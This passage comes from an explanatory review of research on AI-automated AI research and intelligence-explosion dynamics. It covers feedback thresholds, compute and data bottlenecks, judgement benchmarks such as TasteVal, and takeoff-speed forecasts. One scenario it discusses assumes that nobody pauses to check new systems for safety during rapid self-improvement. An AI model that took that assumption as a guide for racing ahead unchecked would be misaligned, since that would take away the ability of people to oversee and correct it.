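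Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With $r = 1$, the next doubling comes as quickly as the last only if research effort has also doubled, which happens if each point raises it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual rate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. At the threshold rate, 16 points would have made research almost 12 times as productive.

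The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves. It also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. Both problems suggest the true return was below 9%, which supports the conclusion that the loop wasn't yet strong enough.

Other weaknesses favor the opposite conclusion. If $r$ is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, below the estimated 9%. (If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 31%.) The 9% also averages over a period when AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return over those points would have been about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The calibration also predates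 METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

So "not yet" is a reasonable reading of the period up to mid-2026, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the three quantities. The comparison would be much stronger if companies measured how much each new model adds to their research instead of asking staff to estimate the total.

### Self-amplifying before it shows

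Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a "reproduction number", a name familiar from epidemics, where it is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. For AI research it is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The numerator starts with $a$, which measures how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away.

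In the automated Jones model, $\chi a$ equals $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ equals $\beta$, so the reproduction number is $r$. Burtsev adds $\chi$, the fraction of useful results that reach the next model. If $a$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.6 when every useful result reaches the next model and 0.8 when half of them do. Keeping people in the process doesn't necessarily lower $\chi$ if they can check and use the AI's results quickly. A fully autonomous system whose results fail their tests could do worse.

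Burtsev argues that AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Just above the threshold, each improvement leads to only slightly more improvement than before. In the middle case in the table, with $r = 1.2$, Burtsev's formula gives an amplification of about 6% a year if an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. An unexpected gain in efficiency would have grown by only that much a year later, which no benchmark could detect.

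The claim is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that the threshold has already been passed. We also can't infer much about danger from it, because a loop that amplifies by 6% a year has hardly changed anything yet. The worry is that automation may keep raising $a$ and $\chi$, so that a loop just above the threshold one year is far above it the next.

Progress can also be fast, and even accelerate, while the reproduction number is below 1. Neither the productivity constant $\delta$ nor the amount of compute appears in $r$, so a company that doubles its chips speeds up its research without changing whether the loop amplifies. In the table's first case, where $r$ is 0.8, efficiency gains slow down only because the stock of chips is fixed. If compute doubles every year instead, the boost from new chips outweighs the drag from harder problems until efficiency is doubling four times a year.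 The rate would take between two and three years to rise from one doubling a year to two. This acceleration would fade if the supply of new chips stopped.

Burtsev's simulations, which start from 2026, show the same thing over a longer period. On a scale that ends at the limit of present methods, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at 50% and superintelligence is at 80%. The scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback, $a$.

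| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with surveys of experts, and picked the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the scenarios aren't forecasts. In the third scenario, the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, yet the wait between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. Most of that reduction comes from feedback that was barely self-amplifying or not self-amplifying at all. A company or government that watched only for the number to pass 1 would miss much of the effect.

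Scenarios with stronger feedback shorten the step from AGI to superintelligence far more than they shorten the time to AGI. In the rapid transition, reaching AGI takes about a fifth as long as it does with no feedback, while the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a hundredth as long. Evidence that AGI will arrive early is therefore only weak evidence that superintelligence will follow quickly.

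The network condition applies to companies as well as to technologies. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.2 from each of the other two through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. None could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open group of developers like this goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while a set of secretive laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though the open group puts 20% less effort into research. A company that measured only its own loop could therefore find it below the threshold even when the industry as a whole is above it.

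### How an accelerating loop runs down

In Jones's equation the exponents never change, so a feedback loop above the threshold stays there, whereas real loops eventually fall below it. Forethought gives the example of world population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, and more food supported more people. That acceleration has since ended. Forethought expects AI's acceleration to end too, because the easiest discoveries come first and $r$ falls as efficiency approaches its physical limits.

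Burtsev's simulations include such a limit. As capability approaches it, $\sigma$ grows without bound, and the reproduction number falls towards zero however strong the feedback is. Some limits are close, and Cunningham and colleagues mention one on the speed of the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast.

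The feedback loop can also fade because AI improves only part of the system. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a stage that uses half of the training compute, it can at most halve the total. The result is a burst of progress that stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network.

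Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty have compared AI research to picking apples with a limited reach. On their account, a new model quickly finds the improvements it is capable of finding, and then running more copies of it helps little. Progress resumes when a more capable model arrives.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that models in Jones's style measure research in a single unit of efficiency, so they wrongly treat an AI that does the same tasks for half the price as equivalent to one that can do tasks no AI could do before. The paper instead models research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. In this model, an explosion driven by software has to meet two conditions instead of one. Most estimates of $r$ concern only efficiency. They could all be right about efficiency but wrong about whether progress accelerates, if AI systems get cheaper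 faster than they learn to do the remaining tasks.

New methods can restart a feedback loop that has faded. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that extends the limit raises the reproduction number at once, because there is more left to find. AI progress might then come in several bursts, each ending when researchers have used up what the latest methods made possible.

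## Limits from computing power, data and human judgement

Jones's equation has a term for researchers but none for the chips on which they run experiments. This omission is serious because people in machine learning mostly find out what works by trying it. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed, much of that labour might be idle for lack of chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, defends the idea that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, but calls this shortage of chips the best objection to it.

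### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements when it doesn't. Research labour and compute are substitutes if careful thought can replace most experiments, but complements if every idea needs a test of a certain size. In that case, adding researchers without adding compute soon stops helping.

Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

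$$F = \big(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $F$ is the amount of research a company completes. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much compute matters. The parameter $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$%. Compute and labour are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

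In this example, labour and compute both start at 1 with equal weight, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and research output rises from 1 to $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, it rises to 5.5.

| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
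|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Progress would speed up as AI systems joined the work, level off at that ceiling, and then slow down as improvements got harder to find. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times the present pace. Critics at Epoch AI used a $\sigma$ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap progress at about six times the present pace.

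After a tenfold rise in labour, a company could hardly tell which row was right or whether it was approaching a ceiling, because the rows for 1, 0.83 and 0.71 range only from 2.4 to 3.2. After a thousandfold rise, they range from 4.9 to 32.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research. In their model, if $\sigma$ is above 1, the earlier condition for acceleration still applies, which is that returns to research, $r$, must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as methods improve. But if improvements did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

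The data cover staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 annual observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

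Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models needed so much more of it that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that labour and experiments are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

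The two versions continued to disagree when Whitfill and Wu changed the data or the method:

| Data or method | $\sigma$ with raw compute | $\sigma$ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

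One of Whitfill and Wu's checks gives a qualitatively different result, although they describe them all as qualitatively similar. When compute prices are calculated the other way, the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes.

Adding training compute to the regression completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. The frontier version relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies split their compute between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

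Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error in this ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but outsiders don't know whether it was. Chips got cheaper, models got larger and staffs grew at the same time, so the 27 observations provide very few independent tests.

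### The case for experiments

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that more statistics of this kind won't resolve the dispute. Ho and Whitfill distrust even their own central estimates of $r$, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. To measure research effort on language models, they counted papers about language, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use a type of connection between layers that came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities.

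Those values of $r$ also leave out any shortage of compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If $\sigma$ is 1, the returns to labour alone are $r$ times labour's share of that spending, which is about one third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, so the feedback loop fades.

They propose three kinds of experiment:

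- Vary data and algorithms separately, to find out how much software progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs still help in large ones.

Few organisations could carry out the last of these at full scale, because it needs a frontier-sized training run. The randomised trial was still only a proposal in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

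*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how far good judgement can replace compute. An AI model or a human expert chose experiments for one of eight machine-learning problems and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. A model that matched the best expert's result in half the chip time would get a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its choice of experiments was worth more than a doubling of compute.

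Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much a model thought while keeping its compute budget fixed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it used more tokens. When they made it think for longer between experiments, total cost rose by 53% and the multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at its normal maximum effort, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain. More thinking can apparently replace some compute, at least on small problems.

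Other experiments provide less evidence about whether labour can substitute for compute. *AIRA_2* (2026) found that the best number of AI research agents grows with the square root of the compute budget, so a team with twice the compute should have about 1.4 times as many agents. But each extra agent uses its own chip time, so this doesn't show what more labour achieves on a fixed stock of chips. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated that people become better value than agents once the budget exceeds a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

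*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which experimenters can change an AI agent's compute budget while keeping everything else the same. The environment would make Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper trial easier to run.

### Doing more with the same chips

Davidson's most important reply is that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and twice as many AI researchers. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the amount of research whatever $\sigma$ is, so the loop again accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1.

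Better algorithms allow more experiments only if experiments can stay small while the largest models grow. If each experiment must use, say, 1% of the largest model's effective compute, experiments grow along with the model, and the number of experiments doesn't rise. So the disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are good enough.

Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. The argument is weaker for individual companies, which may have run as many of these experiments as before by raising their budgets.

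A commenter on Davidson's post adds that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, companies should by now have more chips than their staff could use and be cutting the share of their budgets they spend on compute, but they aren't. This is good evidence against a hard limit from total compute, but not against one from the number of frontier-sized experiments, which has changed far less.

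There is evidence that the biggest gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, and this supports the sceptics. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) combined three improvements that don't depend on scale and got a gain of about 3.5-fold on a small model, whereas improvements that do depend on scale have brought gains of 10 to 50 times or more. However, Lourie and colleagues tuned small models thoroughly and showed that small experiments can sometimes answer questions about large ones.

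More efficient inference would also help by freeing chips for experiments. If a company uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, halving the number of chips the researchers need lets it raise experiment compute by 50%. Even if the researchers needed no chips, experiment compute could only double.

Davidson also thinks the ceilings from economic data are implausibly low. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software, and he thinks this would probably make progress at least ten times faster. A thirtyfold limit also seems low to him. Most economic estimates describe what happens when a firm hires somewhat more workers, not much smarter or faster ones, and they cover much smaller changes in the ratio of labour to capital than such AI researchers would bring. He expects $\sigma$ to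 lie between about 0.83 and 1, so the shortage of compute would matter mainly in the later stages. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. These figures rest on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he describes the post as a quick best guess.

### Large training runs

Even if small experiments are enough to find better methods, someone still has to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

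$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further adds nothing. Automated research would then produce a burst of progress followed by a plateau, until the company got more chips. New chips need power and buildings as well as money, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

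In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. In that model, a slowdown in compute would hold back METR's time horizon both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The researchers assume that software alone can't drive a runaway, so their forecasts aren't evidence against one.

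The length of training runs would also break progress into steps. If each run takes three months, a company can train at most four large models a year in sequence, however fast its researchers work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. If methods become six times as efficient, a company can reach the same capability in two weeks instead of three months. But it can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten the run and to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much the length of training runs would limit progress.

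### Data

A model can learn only so much from poor data, however good its algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including expensive examples for post-training and better filtering of internet text. Filtering looks like a one-off gain, but AI systems could help produce more post-training data, especially practice environments, so that source of progress might last longer.

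*Algorithmic progress in language models* argues that most algorithmic improvements let models get more out of the data they already have, which would make a data shortage less likely. Nobody has yet run the controlled comparison of data and algorithms that Ho and Whitfill propose.

The shortage of data probably depends on the subject. An AI agent working on AI research can change a program, run it and learn from the result almost at once. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, progress may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive. A lack of data could therefore slow improvement in other abilities without stopping the AI research loop.

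### Judgement and tasks without a score

Human judgement could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so abundant labour on some of them can't make up for slow work on those left to people. Progress would come in spurts if research sped up each time a new model took over a few more tasks, then stalled on the rest.

*TasteVal* suggests that one part of judgement is improving very quickly. The best models' compute multiplier, which reflects how fast they reach a good result, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But their final scores, measured against the best expert's result, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

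The best human experts were also more careful than Claude Fable 5.1. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its results.

Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. The test also starts from a problem that someone else has chosen, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

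Researchers can normally check their score while working on any *TasteVal* task. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and its formula. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the human experts used for comparison could see the score. Still, the result is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended projects, in which agents produced poor papers.

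Without an automatic score, the two models lost similar proportions of their multipliers, so there is no sign that the newer model depends less on a score, or that progress from one model to the next is slower without one. If that pattern holds, the lack of an automatic check would delay acceleration by some months instead of preventing it. The pattern may not hold for research whose results take months to judge.

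Better judgement also helps to meet the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15% rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the recent *TasteVal* trend, each point makes experiment compute go about 15% further. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, at this rate, a fully automated company would have a self-sustaining loop if each point also made its AI researchers at least 21% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 15 to 30% for this productivity gain.

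The result changes if people still do much of the work. When a third of research spending goes to human researchers and more than about 30% to experiments, the loop falls short across the whole range. Jaffe and Sherburn must also assume that a trend from small problems on one chip carries over to frontier research.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

All these limits could be weaker for AI research than for other work, so Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which matters for the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm rose no faster than before.

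For example, suppose automated research doubles algorithmic efficiency in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 3. If those doublings add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to broad capability, it rises by 10 points a year throughout. Efficiency accelerates, but each doubling helps less with other work, and the two effects cancel. If the gains per doubling shrank faster than this, broad progress would slow down even as efficiency accelerated. Progress in the wider economy would accelerate only if the gains shrank more slowly.

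Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect progress to speed up in other subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and much of programming. That would still change the world outside AI companies, but very unevenly.

The separation might not last, because a system that is good only at optimisation could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Broad capability could then rise quickly after a long period of ordinary progress, and people who had watched only its past trend would have little warning.

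## How steep the rise could be in calendar time

If shortages of chips, data and judgement don't stop automated research from accelerating, the Jones model implies an extremely steep rise in capability. In the model, once AI does all the research, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date as long as returns to research stay above 1. Ord argues that this result depends on assuming the feedback loop takes no time.

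### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising and eventually exceeds any fixed level. Singular growth is more extreme still, because the quantity would reach infinity at a particular date.

Super-exponential growth doesn't always reach infinity in finite time, though it does in Jones-style equations, where the speed of progress is a power of the current level. Ord gives the example of a score that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the score would rise about 310-fold in the first year and 260,000-fold in the second, but it would still be finite on every date.

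To find out whether a smooth curve reaches infinity, add up the time it needs for each small gain. If $f(A)$ is the speed of progress at level $A$, the total time is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The total is finite when $f(A) = A^2$, so growth is singular, and infinite when $f(A) = A$, which gives exponential growth. $f(A) = A\log A$ lies between the two and produces super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Ord thinks research could follow this formula if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way in smooth equations, but this behavior becomes normal once the loop takes time to complete.

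### The length of one trip round the loop

A better AI system can't help with research until someone has built it. The generation time is how long an improved system takes to produce the next improvement. If it is fixed at three months, only 20 generations fit into five years. Each generation adds a finite amount of progress, so the total after five years is finite, however fast the gains grow.

The difference is large even leaving infinity aside. In the earlier example with returns to research of 2, a smooth curve doubles efficiency in the first 12 months and reaches infinity after 5.3 years. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only every three months, and that the system in use at the start of each three-month period determines the gain.

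| Years | Efficiency, smooth curve | Efficiency, three-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 103 | 33 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 190 |
| 6 | Past the infinite date | 3,000 |

The three-month loop still produces super-exponential growth. The first pass through the loop raises efficiency by 16% and the twenty-fourth by 134%. By then efficiency doubles in less than three months, even though each pass still takes three months. Ord therefore warns against treating a shrinking doubling time as a sign of singular growth.

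His theorem states exactly what singular growth needs. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th trip and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that the time per trip must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. The second means that the gains must add up without limit. A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing better on the other.

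In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. He imagined AI systems taking over the work that keeps doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling makes these systems run twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

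Real chip factories couldn't keep halving the time each doubling takes. If no doubling in Solomonoff's series could take less than a month, the first five would still take less than four years in total. After that, growth would remain finite, but computers would get about 4,000 times faster each year.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the first, the $n$th trip takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. The trip times don't shrink quite fast enough for growth to be singular. Yet if capability starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four trips, which take just over two years. In the second, the $n$th trip takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. That growth is singular, but capability takes about 100 years to become infinite, and after 90 years it is only about 225 times what the first trip added.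 The first example is far more worrying for anyone concerned about having time to react.

### What sets a minimum

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are slow by nature. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and a better recipe for the main training run takes months to have an effect. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research. If the model itself never changed, the agent would probably soon run out of useful changes.

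Post-training falls between these extremes. Experiments also take a minimum amount of time. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect that if AI makes the coding in a research project about 100 times faster, algorithmic progress will become only about five times faster, because researchers will still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. Chan and colleagues add that infinite progress in finite time is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

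The effect of a minimum trip time depends on when progress reaches it. Suppose each trip doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later trip takes 20% less time than the last. Without a minimum, efficiency reaches infinity after 30 months. If trips can't take less than half a month, growth is the same for the first 28 months, and efficiency rises about 4,000-fold. Over the next two months, it doubles only about four more times.

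### From human speed to machine speed, then a plateau

On the path that Ord finds quite plausible, progress goes through four phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens each trip, so the growth rate climbs and progress is super-exponential.
- The trips reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
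- Capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens.

In the half-month example, the third phase would bring 24 doublings a year, a 17-million-fold gain. That pace couldn't last long, because Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation. At 24 doublings a year, software would reach the lower limit in ten months and the upper one in a little over two years.

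An intelligence explosion could stop short of the best possible intelligence. Ord points out that a lack of training data could stop it, as could the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. A system could also get stuck because of weaknesses in the AI that started the explosion. Two explosions might therefore end at quite different levels of intelligence.

None of this makes automated research safe. If AI made progress ten times faster and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

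### Does retraining block the explosion?

A company usually trains each new leading model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that this would slow acceleration but not stop it.

The argument starts from a rough estimate that, under full automation, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling and raises the total from five to six.

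Retraining makes little difference in the central case. Each doubling of software takes 89% as long as the one before instead of 87%, and the whole acceleration lasts about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If the pace would have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining makes it double with every second one, and the acceleration lasts about 70% longer.

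Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, when software progress is about ten times faster than today. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity, a stand-in for whatever its real limit is.

| Doublings of software before its pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
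| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are much longer than 20% because the company in the spreadsheet enters the explosion with slow training runs. If automation arrived gradually, the company would have had time to shorten those runs. Retraining therefore slows the explosion most when automation arrives suddenly. Forethought considers an explosion in less than ten months unlikely if training runs take about three months, but much more plausible if they take a month or less.

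Both calculations assume that a company can keep shortening its training runs, which requires splitting the work across enough chips. Ord's objection applies here, since at some point the runs would stop getting shorter. On the other hand, the spreadsheet leaves out post-training and more efficient inference, which could improve the AI workforce without retraining.

### How many years of progress in how few months

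Forecasters often describe the speed of an intelligence explosion by how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into a shorter period. The most careful estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario starts when a company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the stock of chips then stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

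Their simulation draws four numbers at random:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- Returns to research start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as software improves.
- Software has room for 6 to 16 more tenfold improvements.
- Doubling the AI workforce makes progress between 1.1 and 1.5 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so with a fixed stock of chips, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. The third column below shows the results, and the last shows the chance that the initial speed-up is large enough by itself, assuming, as they do, that each doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely.

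| Progress | Time it takes | Chance in the simulation | Chance from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year odds are almost the same as the odds from the initial speed-up alone. The runs that accelerate seem to offset those that slow down or hit the ceiling over a full year, so the feedback loop mainly affects the odds of shorter bursts. Someone who thinks full automation would make software progress only three times faster at first should therefore put the chance of three years of progress in one year well below 57%, even if they accept the rest of the model.

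Adding the time for retraining changes these odds by at most two percentage points. The broad conclusion also holds if AI's contribution builds up over several years. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. Estimating the distance to the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork, and they assume that extra labour can partly replace compute for experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute.

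Chan and colleagues use a simpler calculation to get their figure of a tenfold faster pace after about a year and a half. In it, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. Those 17 months produce as much software progress as a little over three years at today's pace, which Davidson and Houlden would count as less than two years of overall progress. This path is therefore much slower than their typical one, mainly because it starts at today's pace instead of with a sudden speed-up.

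That calculation sets $\lambda$ to 1.40, so doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, but Jones's equation allows a $\lambda$ of at most 1. With $\lambda$ set to 1 and the same returns to research, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The end of the path is less plausible than the beginning. Once progress is ten times faster, each doubling takes about two weeks, and the formula reaches infinity about two months later, which is less time than one large training run takes today.

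### AI 2027 and its successor

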